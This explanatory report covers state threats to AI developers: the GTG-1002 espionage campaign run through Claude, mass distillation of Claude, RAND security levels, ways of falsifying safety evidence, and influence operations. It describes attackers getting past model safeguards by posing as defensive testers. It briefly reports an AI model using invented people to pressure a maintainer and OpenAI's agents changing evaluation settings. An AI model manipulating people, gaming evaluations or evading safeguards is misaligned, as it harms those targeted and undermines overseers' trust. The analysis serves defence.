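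OpenAI called the group a suspected China-based adversary. The public evidence for a link to China is fairly limited. The spying software was a variant of a tool that Chinese-speaking hackers have used for years, but the original tool's code is public, so others could have adapted it. Proofpoint thought the attackers probably wanted unpublished information about generative AI, but it did not link the campaign to a particular state objective with high confidence. China's government routinely denies sponsoring hacking.

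OpenAI also found SweetSpecter using ChatGPT to do research for its hacking. One group can therefore attack a developer and misuse its products at the same time, though the developer needs different defences against each.

### The espionage campaign run through Claude

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for the group behind the November 2025 case, in which Claude carried out successive stages of an attack. The company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group told Claude that it was a security company doing defensive testing. It targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Claude did 80–90% of the work, according to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated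 cyberattack*. The attackers got into a few of the organisations.

Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. ASPI's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025), a collection of analyses from an Australian security think tank, notes that the company did not reveal how it reached that conclusion. Anthropic could see the attackers' accounts and instructions, so it may well have good evidence, but outsiders cannot check it.

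Anthropic supplied the model used in this campaign and was not the target. GTG-1002 defeated Anthropic's safeguards for a time, which is a failure of monitoring after release, but the group was not trying to change what Anthropic believed about Claude.

### The 151 million exchanges

The Alibaba-linked distillation campaign was far larger than either of these operations. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026, an average of about 1.6 million a day. It says the operators extracted Claude's written reasoning and used it to help train three versions of Alibaba's Qwen models.

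Anthropic tied the accounts to a single effort because they all used one fixed prompt, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), a Brazilian report. The shared prompt is good evidence of coordination but does not identify the coordinator. The accounts are poor evidence of who that was, since some also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic says the operators also used Claude to help build Alibaba's internal systems for developing models, and such work can easily reveal an employer.

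An earlier count suggests that public accusations did little to deter the operators. In a 10 June letter to two senators, Anthropic reported 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. If the two counts measure the same thing, at least 122 million exchanges came after 5 June, and the daily rate rose from about 640,000 to at least 2.2 million. The increase would be smaller if Anthropic later found more traffic from the earlier period, which it may have done.

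AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports that the US agencies that backed Anthropic's accusation in September said the copying was "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a much weaker claim than saying the government directed the copying. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* says the agencies named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

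Some of Anthropic's findings are evidence against close state control. Anthropic says Moonshot silently passed its customers' requests to Claude, including surveillance footage from a user who was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. Some of the footage came from cameras outside military facilities. A government directing the operation would presumably have kept that material away from an American company.

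China rejects the accusations. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed the country's progress to self-reliance and told the United States to stop making unfounded claims. Chinese embassy spokesperson Liu Chang called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI industry (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). Alibaba did not immediately respond to AP or Bloomberg.

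A more specific rebuttal appeared after the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. It quotes Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, as saying that distillation is a standard technique and that Anthropic is trying to hold back competitors. Distillation is standard, and developers often use it on their own models, but that does not answer the charge of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic later accused SenseTime of buying harvested Claude transcripts.

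The copying matters to governments even if none of them ordered it. Just Security warns that extracted capabilities could reach China's military and intelligence services through the country's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military organisations. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the copy. But the operators never had Claude's weights, and Anthropic saw no attempts to copy Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public cannot use.

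### RAND's security levels

RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, cover break-ins. Each level describes defences meant to hold against attackers with the matching operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. RAND first defined the levels for model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since added a matching set, ISL1 to ISL5, for algorithmic insights.

The levels are cumulative, and the insight levels build on the protections for weights. The table gives examples of what each insight level involves.

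| Level | Meant to stop | Examples of protection for insights | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, encrypted disks, software that detects intrusions on key machines | Very small |
| 2 | Most professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, exit procedures for leavers, protection for whistleblowers | Small |
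| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments, no personal devices for AI research, monitoring for unusual staff behaviour | Noticeable |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state institutions | Networks cut off from the internet, two-person access, shielded rooms, limits on travel and publication | Likely to reshape the company |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation, government-style vetting, no staff shared between the most secret compartments | Severe |

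RAND is more cautious about its highest security level, SL5, than about SL4. It says a system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most of the operations it is meant to stop, while a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

From level 2 up, RAND expects weights to stay on servers, not laptops, a rule that would be nearly impossible to apply to ideas. A developer can also protect the two assets at different levels, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its research methods if it thinks attackers mainly want the weights.

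RAND (2024) listed several urgent measures for protecting weights, including keeping fewer copies, authorising fewer people to access them and running programmes to detect insider threats. None was in wide use at the time, but RAND thought developers could adopt all of them within a year. Its newer guide, *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), sets out 262 controls against 31 attack vectors and estimates that they would take 6 to 12 months to implement. A developer that started when the guide came out in August 2026 would finish between February and August 2027. It would then have protection designed to stop criminals and insiders, but would still have to build defences against states.

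### What the top levels would cost

At ISL4, researchers could work remotely only from approved fixed locations. The company would review staff's publications and social media and require staff to report certain relationships. It would ban AI coding assistants that run outside its own systems, so it could keep using AI for programming only by running the models inside its secure network.

ISL5 would also severely restrict travel, end remote work on the protected insights and possibly house staff on site. Nobody could belong to more than one of the most secret compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this especially hard for AI research, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. If a system broke down, staff would have to wait rather than relax a rule to get it working.

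Some of these measures would take years to put in place, particularly secure buildings and vetted staff, and may need government help. A developer that waits until its models clearly need SL5 will therefore be too late. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* begins a fuller specification and tries to fit the requirements to AI data centres without sacrificing more productivity than necessary.

The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed that the top levels would be protective and expensive, but disagreed about whether the protection would be worth the cost. Their views on physical defences, such as soundproof rooms, differed partly by background. Several cybersecurity specialists doubted the value of these defences, while most experts from the intelligence world thought them essential.

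Secrecy on this scale would also make outside oversight harder. An evaluator might need government vetting to enter the building and separate permission for each compartment, and few people would qualify for both. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has called for independent evaluators to get access to companies' internal systems, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Developers can have both strong security and outside scrutiny, but only if they plan evaluators' access as they design the security.

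Some measures in the ISL4 benchmark, such as write-once storage, would protect test records as well as secrets. Compulsory holidays could expose an employee whose deception needs daily attention, because somebody else would do their job for a fortnight. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cover integrity only where it affects confidentiality, so a company could reach a high level without anyone checking whether its safety summaries match its test results.

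### The December 2026 assessment

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI are at SL3 or just below. The claim came from two unnamed people familiar with security assessments of the companies, and Reuters could not verify it independently.

Two other pieces of evidence support it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper on the record that they were "not even fully" at SL3. Gupta also reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state hackers using advanced methods. The company added that it did not believe any leading developer had reached the necessary level.

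The general finding is credible, but the exact grade is uncertain. RAND does not intend its levels as a compliance test, and two competent assessors could grade the same company differently.

In practice, the difference between SL3 and slightly less than SL3 mostly affects protection against insiders and organised criminals. Neither grade is adequate against China or Russia, since SL3 is not designed to stop even those states' standard operations. A state attack could still fail, and ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli account of the story, notes that the Financial Times reported no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

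The assessment also concerns weights, which a sensible company protects more carefully than almost anything else. More people handle test records and draft safety reports, using more ordinary software, so these are probably less secure than the grade suggests, though neither company has published an assessment of them.

Anthropic told the newspaper that protecting the most powerful models from states was a national security problem. ynet reports that the company has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and tightened restrictions on the computers used for development. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do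 much more and that the government should require them to.

### How an attack on oversight would differ

The operations described so far aimed to obtain information or capability, whereas an attack on the oversight process would aim to cause a wrong decision. The last column of the table is an inference because no known state operation belongs in it.

| | 2024 phishing | GTG-1002 | Alibaba-linked copying | Attack on safety evidence |
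|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Probably unpublished AI research | Other organisations' data | Training material for a rival model | A mistaken decision about a model |
| Patience | Can try again for years | Lasts until the supplier bans the accounts | Months, with new accounts replacing banned ones | Has to be ready before a particular decision |
| Stealth | Needed until the secrets are out | Has to hide its purpose from the supplier | Hides the customer, but hardly the volume | Needed before the decision and long afterwards |
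| Risk of attribution | Moderate, and governments expect spying | High, because the supplier keeps records | High, with modest consequences so far | Depends on the route, with potentially severe consequences |
| Sign of success | Secrets arrive | Stolen data arrives | The rival model improves | The developer makes the desired decision, perhaps for other reasons |

Falsification is harder than theft because it has to happen in time to affect a decision. A spy who misses this month's research notes can steal next month's, but an altered test result is useless if it arrives after the developer has decided whether to release the model. A state would need to know the developer's internal schedule, which is one reason it might start by stealing information.

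Falsification also has to stay secret for longer than theft, because the developer can repeat the test once it discovers a false result. States already put much effort into concealment. The Russian operators that Anthropic linked to Midnight Blizzard read victims' WhatsApp messages without marking them as read, and stopped victims' computers from receiving updates that might have detected their software. Anthropic identified the group by its language, methods and targets, and by consistency with earlier public reporting. The group left much of this evidence by using the American company's own models for its work, an obvious mistake that a state attacking the company could avoid.

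The attacker would also struggle to tell whether the operation had worked. Suppose a state lowers a model's danger score and the developer releases the model a week later. The developer might have released it anyway, or a second team might have noticed the false score and begun watching to see who changed it.

As of early December 2026, no public case shows a state corrupting a frontier developer's safety evidence. In the closest known case, OpenAI's own agents changed the settings of an evaluation in July, and nobody has linked them to a government.

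The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that it has never happened. Suppose somebody thought there was a 20% chance that a state had carried out one such operation, and that an operation of this kind would have a 10% chance of becoming public. Having heard of none, they should lower their estimate only slightly:

(0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80) ≈ 18%

The same calculation would apply to any alleged activity that is hard to detect, so it is not a reason to believe this allegation. The 20% figure must be based on other evidence, and the best source is what states have done to other industries.

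### Stuxnet and Triton

Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. While it interfered with the machines, it showed the operators recordings of normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges. Experts widely attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially admitted responsibility.

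The Triton attack targeted a different part of an industrial plant, the controllers that shut it down when conditions become dangerous. In 2017, attackers reached these controllers at a Saudi petrochemical site. The security company FireEye found that they had been in the target's networks for almost a year before they reached a computer that managed the controllers. FireEye later linked the operation to a Russian government research institute, which the US Treasury sanctioned in 2020. Russia has denied involvement.

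Triton and Stuxnet show that states will attack the systems people rely on to judge whether something is safe. Triton is the closer precedent for an attack on oversight because it targeted the independent check, while Stuxnet is closer to falsifying evidence. In both cases the attackers needed detailed knowledge of one particular site, just as someone falsifying a test would need to know how the developer reaches its decisions.

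The analogy is weaker in other respects. A controller follows its program every time, so an attacker can rehearse on the same model of controller, but a release review depends on people who may ask unexpected questions or request the original log. Iran could not easily buy new centrifuges, while an AI developer can often repeat a test in days.

The biggest difference is the aim. Stuxnet was meant to slow Iran's nuclear program, whereas a false "safe" result would speed a developer up, at least until something went wrong. A state that wanted to delay an American company would do better to forge evidence of danger, which could trigger a pause, or secretly sabotage a training run. A false "safe" result would suit a state that wanted a specific altered model deployed or hoped for a damaging accident.

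Triton was discovered after the attackers' changes failed a comparison between the safety system's duplicate processors, which caused the system to shut the plant down and led to an investigation. A developer could likewise stop a release automatically when two separate records of a test disagree.

### Would a state prefer sabotage or theft?

Arnold (2025) argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that China might gain a decisive lead in AI through espionage, sabotage or both, and that American laboratories are vulnerable to both. He wants the government to treat the laboratories as strategic national assets. He cites China's extensive theft of intellectual property, which is stronger evidence for the threat of espionage than for the threat of sabotage.

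The argument for expecting sabotage depends mainly on whether AI's value shifts from commercial to military. While AI is chiefly a commercial product, a country that is behind can profit by copying it. If a model gives one country's armed forces an advantage that others cannot match in time, a country that is behind has more reason to damage or delay the model. Stealing the model may not be enough, because the weights are of limited use to a military that lacks the chips to run them at scale.

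Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang took this reasoning further in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems close to giving its owner dominance, and they think the threat could deter such projects. Deterrence only works if the rival knows about the threat, so secretly altering a safety report would deter nobody. Their argument therefore gives more reason to expect attacks on data centres and training runs than on safety evidence.

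Most states will probably continue to prefer theft, especially those with an AI industry that can use what they steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. Stealing a year's worth of improvements could therefore cut a thief's computing needs by nearly two-thirds. AI developers' unpublished discoveries are also becoming more valuable to intelligence services. On 2 December the US National Security Agency warned that some of these discoveries threatened existing encryption.

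Sabotage also puts the attacker's valuable access at risk. If an intelligence service reads a developer's internal reports every week, altering one of them risks an investigation that ends the operation. Spying rarely leads to more than sanctions, prosecutions and expulsions, but a government might treat deliberate interference with a military system much more seriously.

China has a further reason for caution if its companies are copying American models as extensively as Anthropic claims, because a hidden bias planted in Claude might pass into Qwen through the copied answers. The US agencies also advised developers to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the copied material is less useful. This mild form of sabotage gives anyone who relies on copying a reason to worry about what they have copied. China is also exposed to dangerous models released in the United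 States, since criminals in China can get them over the internet.

Attackers also tend to take the easiest route to what they want. When Anthropic's safeguards made it hard to distil hacking skills from its Fable model, operators from Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) switched to an older Claude model and a model from another American company. Copying and theft are currently easier than deceiving a developer, and their reward is more certain.

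Theft seems likely to remain a more common aim than sabotage. Sabotage becomes more plausible where a state has little hope of catching up or where a particular model is going into military use, and attacks on training would probably come before attacks on safety evidence. But a state does not have to choose between theft and sabotage in advance, because access gained for theft may also let it change records later, perhaps during a crisis. A developer that finds a state intruder should therefore check which test results the intruder could have altered and repeat the important ones, even if all the evidence suggests ordinary spying.

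## Comparison with coordinated influence operations

A government that wants to slow down an American AI developer can try to sway public opinion instead of tampering with the company's records. An influence operation is a coordinated and deceptive effort to shape what an audience believes or does, usually through false identities. Its operators need accounts and a message, but no stolen password or recruited employee. In 2026, investigators exposed several such campaigns about AI, attributing some to operators in China and linking others to groups that support the American AI industry.

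In an influence operation, the deception is about who is speaking, and the message may be true. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) defines influence operations as efforts to influence public debate or decisions that rely at least partly on covert activity, and distinguishes them from disinformation, the deliberate spreading of false information. For example, a contractor in China who poses as a mother in Ohio and posts a link to an accurate news story is taking part in an influence operation, though a real mother in Ohio who posts the same link is not.

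### How operations spread

Operators start by planting a message at what Nimmo calls an insertion point, such as a Facebook group, a hashtag or one journalist's inbox. They then need a breakout, in which someone outside the operation passes the message to a new audience.

In Russia's 2016 operation against the US Democratic Party, military intelligence officers stole thousands of emails, invented an activist hacker to publish them, and offered them to journalists. WikiLeaks then volunteered to host further leaks, arguing that they would have more impact on its site. The party's chair and other senior staff later resigned.

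It is much harder to establish whether a campaign changed anyone's mind. Researchers would have to poll the audience before, during and after it, and separate its effect from everything else people had heard. Often they don't know what the operators wanted. In May 2016 a Russian troll factory covertly organised both a protest against an Islamic centre in Houston and a counter-protest. Fewer than a dozen people came to the protest and about 60 to the counter-protest, and nobody was hurt. Outsiders still don't know whether the organisers considered that a success.

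Nimmo, then head of investigations at the social media analytics company Graphika, proposed the six-category Breakout Scale, which measures how far a message travels rather than whether it persuaded anyone.

| Category | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, with no spread beyond the community where the message started | Accounts that sent 15,000 tweets about Polish protesters within minutes in 2017, then fell silent |
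| Two | Spread to new communities on one platform, or several platforms with no spread | Spamouflage, a pro-China network with hundreds of accounts on three platforms in 2019 |
| Three | Spread to new communities on several platforms | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before the press covered it |
| Four | Coverage in mainstream media | Tweets from two Russian accounts that the Los Angeles Times embedded in a 2017 article |
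| Five | Repetition by a celebrity or prominent politician | The musician Roger Waters' false claim that a Syrian rescue group was fake |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The 2016 leak of Democratic Party emails |

A higher category means more potential impact, but the lower categories in particular are weak indicators of audience size. Spamouflage reached Category Two by using three platforms, although all the reactions to its posts came from its own accounts. A Category One operation that appealed to a single large community could have had more real readers.

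The Breakout Scale is also a poor guide to operations that do not need to reach many people, as *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) points out. This limitation matters for protecting oversight processes, because an attacker might need to sway only one official or evaluator. When Claude Mythos 5 used invented people to pressure an open-source maintainer, the scale would have put the attempt in its lowest category until it worked.

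### The two campaigns OpenAI found

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned. OpenAI named the first group "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese, asking for short English comments in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. The comments and accompanying cartoons blamed data centres for rising household electricity bills. Several comments were about a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power stations in advance to be available. These appeared on X beside links to genuine news stories about the auction.

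The same operators also tried to reach Chinese people living abroad. They asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at the dissident Li Ying, but it refused.

The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons criticising American trade and technology policy. The operators specified that the cartoons should show President Trump and leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping. They also asked for material in Italian, Japanese and the Traditional Chinese used in Taiwan.

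OpenAI linked this group to a rumour about its own security. Beginning in late 2025, a set of X accounts posted variations on one complaint, that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data and their lives had suffered as a result. OpenAI says the claims were entirely false. Outsiders cannot verify this, but the accounts themselves looked fabricated. They were all created in late 2025, had few or no followers, and had posted very little else. X appears to have suspended them all on its own initiative.

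OpenAI rated Tech and Tariffs, including the rumour, as Category One. Most of the posts drew little or no response, and OpenAI found no sign that the rumour had spread beyond X or that any genuine account with a large following had repeated it. OpenAI did not rate Data Center Bandwagon, but found no meaningful breakout from it either. By Nimmo's definitions, that campaign would be Category Two if the operators posted on several platforms, as OpenAI says they did, or Category One if it stayed on X.

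### How good is the attribution?

Investigators have to establish where the operators are, who they work for, and whether a government directed them. For Data Center Bandwagon, the evidence on location and employer is fairly good. The operators wrote in Chinese, used software that disguised their location, and edited their own work reports with ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded that they were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The evidence does not show that Beijing ordered a campaign against data centres, because a contractor may choose its own topics to impress a client.

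The evidence is weaker for Tech and Tariffs. The operators used terms common in China's public security system, and one described its accounts as a "water army", a Chinese expression for coordinated accounts that flood a discussion. OpenAI could not establish which institution the operators belonged to.

The evidence about who spread the rumour is weaker still, because ChatGPT had not written any of the posts spreading it and OpenAI had only the accounts' public behaviour to go on. Accounts spreading the rumour repeatedly promoted accounts from Tech and Tariffs, and once both groups quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. Each extra inference makes the conclusion less certain. If OpenAI were 90% sure that Tech and Tariffs came from China and 80% sure that the same operators were behind the rumour, it should be only 72% sure that Chinese operators spread the rumour.

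A coordinated influence operation has targeted individual companies before. In 2022, the Spamouflage network used false accounts to denigrate Lynas Rare Earths, an Australian mining company that planned a processing plant in Texas. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) reports that accounts posing as Texans encouraged opposition to such plants. The network later targeted a Canadian company and an American one after announcements about new production in North America. ASPI and the security company Mandiant concluded that the aim was to damage competitors to China's dominant rare-earths industry.

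The Lynas case makes it more plausible that Chinese operators would target OpenAI. OpenAI also notes that the rumour appeared as Trump announced new tariffs and shortly after China's Communist Party made AI a priority for its next five-year plan. This timing is weaker evidence, because Chinese plans name many priority industries and tension over technology has lasted for years, so almost any campaign against an American technology company would seem well timed.

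OpenAI, like Anthropic, can see only its own users. It had reported in February that Chinese strategy favours running Chinese open-weight models locally, so the campaigns it caught may be among the less careful ones.

### X's 200 accounts

On 27 August, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts in a single bot farm. About 200 of them, or 0.1%, had posted about American AI and energy policy, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). X did not name the accounts or publish how many people had seen the posts.

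X's announcement that Chinese bots had fuelled the backlash against data centres received 3.2 million views. The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, searched an archive of suspended accounts for an obscure hashtag from X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Linvill concluded that no real people had seen the posts and that X had rediscovered the campaign OpenAI described in June.

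A single hashtag could not have covered all the activity, so the remaining accounts may have been more effective. X has data that could show whether they were, but it has not published that data or explained what the other 199,800 accounts were doing.

Outside researchers used to answer such questions routinely. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* describes how Twitter (now X) gave researchers six datasets on suspected Chinese and Iranian networks before the 2022 US midterm elections. DiResta, who wrote the article, worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which helped analyse the datasets. Of the 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) had no likes. The number of fake accounts measures the operators' effort, which DiResta stresses is not evidence of impact.

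Publicity can also help a failed campaign. Nimmo notes that even hostile coverage may help an operation by introducing it to a new audience, and Category Four includes operations that mainstream media merely report on. X and the news outlets that covered its announcement almost certainly showed the cartoons to more Americans than the bots did.

### What Graphika found

Graphika had been tracking opposition to data centres on several platforms for about a year when OpenAI published its report. In WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*, Graphika analyst Dina Sadek said that domestic American actors were leading the online conversation. Graphika had seen no organised or large-scale operation that it could trace to a foreign actor, with two partial exceptions. One was a network of AI-generated commentators who occasionally mentioned American technology companies. The other was a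 set of Facebook pages, often with administrators in Bangladesh, that might exist only to earn money.

In July, Graphika published its own investigation of AI-generated commentators, *Pundit by Prompt* (Sadek and Turner, 2026). Sadek and Turner identified more than 300 accounts, channels and pages across YouTube, Facebook, TikTok, X and smaller sites. Over 150 of them used recurring invented experts, and more than 140 were YouTube channels with fake videos of real journalists, academics and business leaders. Much of the commentary was factual and unbiased, but anti-Western and pro-China themes recurred.

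Unlike the bots on X, these channels attracted real viewers, some of whom asked the invented experts questions. But Sadek and Turner could not identify the operators or confirm that they were working together, and thought some might just want advertising revenue. They found that the accounts probably shared tools for producing content, which would also be expected if several people had copied a profitable formula.

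A third Graphika investigation has firmer attribution but a different subject. In October, *The #Americans* described accounts linked to Spamouflage that posed as American voters before the midterm elections. Most responses to the accounts came from within their own networks, but the operators had apparently taken over one Philippine culture account with more than 200,000 followers. Operators who fail to attract followers may therefore still be able to reach an audience by buying or stealing an established account.

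### Real opponents and foreign agents

Industry supporters were blaming China before OpenAI published anything. On 5 June, Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reported that pro-AI groups believed Chinese bots were stirring up opposition to data centres. House Republicans had asked the White House and the FBI about foreign campaigns, relying partly on a report from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a cryptocurrency advocacy group. The report claimed a chain of non-profit funding connected opponents of data centres to the Chinese Communist Party. Part of its evidence was that Chinese state media had covered the protests and rising energy costs, although many American outlets had covered them too.

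The opposition is far too large for the known campaigns to explain. A University of Pennsylvania survey in early August found that 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up from 49% in February and March. That would be about 160 million adults, compared with X's 200 accounts. The posts Linvill found also came before the increase, and nobody had reacted to them.

Politicians of both parties have responded to that opposition. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, froze data centre construction in August and said he had done so after listening to constituents, not because of anything China had said. The auction described in the bots' posts had in fact reached its price cap, and X did not call any of their claims untrue.

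Some politicians treated X's announcement as explaining the whole dispute. DiResta reports that they inflated 200 accounts to 200,000, and compares this with how some on the left blamed "Russian bots" for too much after 2016. According to Deseret News' *Chinese social media bots push anti data center talking points* (2026), Senator Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania said of those behind the campaign that "they want us to lose".

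Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told reporters that every account of Chinese propaganda about data centres he had seen came from a large technology company with an interest in building them. OpenAI depends on data centres, and so do the AI businesses of Elon Musk, who owns X, which is a good reason to want both companies' data. OpenAI's report deserves more trust than X's announcement because it includes examples and its reasoning, and because it concludes that the campaigns failed. A company that wanted to blame China for public criticism would not invent that conclusion.

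The Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters that it had not read OpenAI's report but opposed groundless attacks on China, according to *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* (Wolens, 2026).

People who criticise a developer's safety practices could face the same accusation. A developer embarrassed by an outside evaluation might point out that foreign accounts were promoting it, which could be true without having any bearing on whether the evaluation was right.

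### Domestic campaigns

Nimmo's scale applies to any influence operation, including those Americans run under false identities. In *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, Lorenz and Johnston link several sockpuppets (accounts whose operators pretend to be someone else) to Leading the Future. This super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums, has ties to OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The accounts attacked and parodied the super PAC's opponents with lewd and offensive memes.

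One account, "Doomers are dumb", appeared on X ten days after the founding of Build American AI, a non-profit that is tied to the super PAC and does not disclose its donors. The account posted generic jokes until October, then turned to AI around the time Build American AI began to campaign. It argued most often with "Jonathan Doomer", who claimed to have quit a job to warn people about AI and had begun posting about it on the same day. The matching dates suggest that somebody staged the quarrel, much as the Russian troll factory organised both sides in Houston. However, dates alone would be weak evidence of who paid for it.

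Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of AI companies, also investigated a news site called The Wire by Acutus. In April 2026, a "Michael Chen" from the site emailed Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small AI governance non-profit, to ask for comment on an AI bill in Tennessee. Johnston writes in Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that he could find no such reporter.

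The site had no bylines or named editors, but had published 94 articles in less than four months. An AI-text detector classified 69% of them as entirely AI-generated and another 28% as partly AI-generated. The site's public code included a button for generating a story draft, and according to the site's records, the final review of an article typically took 44 seconds. The site's automated reviewer had marked 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision, but the site published them anyway.

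The evidence that AI wrote most of the site is strong, because the detector results and the site's code both indicate it. The evidence about its backers is weaker. According to the article's headline, the super PAC "appears" to be funding the site, and Johnston points to links with Targeted Victory, a firm he describes as central to the super PAC's political work. A consultancy can have many clients, so these links do not establish which client ordered an article, or whether OpenAI knew about it.

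Acutus describes itself as a collaborative platform for independent, expert-sourced journalism. Representatives of an OpenAI-affiliated super PAC explained their campaigning in 2025 by saying they faced a "vast force" trying to slow AI and take American jobs, according to The San Francisco Standard's *OpenAI thinks its critics are funded by billionaires*. That statement predates both investigations and does not address either.

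Johnston has an interest in discrediting the industry, and OpenAI has an interest in discrediting its opponents. Johnston's 94 articles and X's 200 accounts are evidence of effort, but they don't show how many people believed what they read.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

Companies can also pressure critics openly. In 2025, during its litigation with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and at least two other AI governance groups. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. OpenAI demanded documents about any role Musk had in founding Encode, and Encode's communications with Musk and with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said there were no such documents.

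OpenAI acted in its own name and through a court, so this was not an influence operation. The recipients knew who was making the demand and could dispute it in public, as Calvin did.

OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the subpoenas were meant to reveal who had funded the groups, some of whose backers might own stakes in competitors. OpenAI had more reason to suspect another group it subpoenaed, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, which helped write a California bill that would have blocked OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. The coalition disclosed neither its members nor its funders. OpenAI complained to a state regulator that the coalition's president had no record of political activity and might be a front for others. A founding member said the group stayed anonymous because its members feared retribution from OpenAI.

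It is reasonable to ask who pays for a campaign, and Johnston asked the same thing about Acutus. But a small non-profit has to spend time and money answering a subpoena even when it has nothing to hide. A developer with a large legal budget can therefore discourage criticism without intending to, and the same would be true if it subpoenaed an evaluator.

### Indirect routes to the oversight process

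The campaigns above concerned energy, trade, legislation and reputations, and none targeted a safety test. An influence operation could still affect the oversight process through the people who write its rules or carry it out.

Lawmakers decide what evaluators may see and which incidents developers must report. Fake constituents and news articles could make a bill seem more or less popular than it is. In the nearest known example, someone using what was almost certainly a false name emailed the advocacy group Encode about a pending AI bill in Tennessee.

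Regulators are vulnerable in a different way because they have to read what people send them. The rumour about ChatGPT data was in effect a false incident report, published on X instead of submitted to an agency. Reviewing 5,000 false complaints at ten minutes each would take an agency more than 800 hours, or about five months of one employee's time. A genuine report might wait behind them, or an official might dismiss it because it resembled the others. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) leaves open whether AI-generated campaigns change public opinion, but false complaints could do damage without persuading anyone.

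An influence operation could use true information to damage public trust in evaluators. For example, METR and Redwood Research disclosed that OpenAI had given them free use of models for their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Fake accounts could repeat this thousands of times to suggest that the investigators had sold their conclusions, and the evaluators could not deny that they had received free use. The aim might be to make the public ignore an unfavourable report or distrust a favourable one.

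Harassment could work faster than persuasion. The Data Center Bandwagon operators were already trying to abuse named dissidents, so they would need only new targets. Frontier AI evaluation is a small field, so the loss would be noticeable if a dozen experienced people left or stopped speaking publicly.

Stolen documents would make any of these campaigns more powerful. Nimmo found that most Category Six operations involved hackers leaking genuine material. Someone who stole a developer's draft risk reports could publish an early, alarming result and leave out the later test that corrected it. The published pages would be authentic, and the developer would have to reveal more confidential information to explain what was missing.

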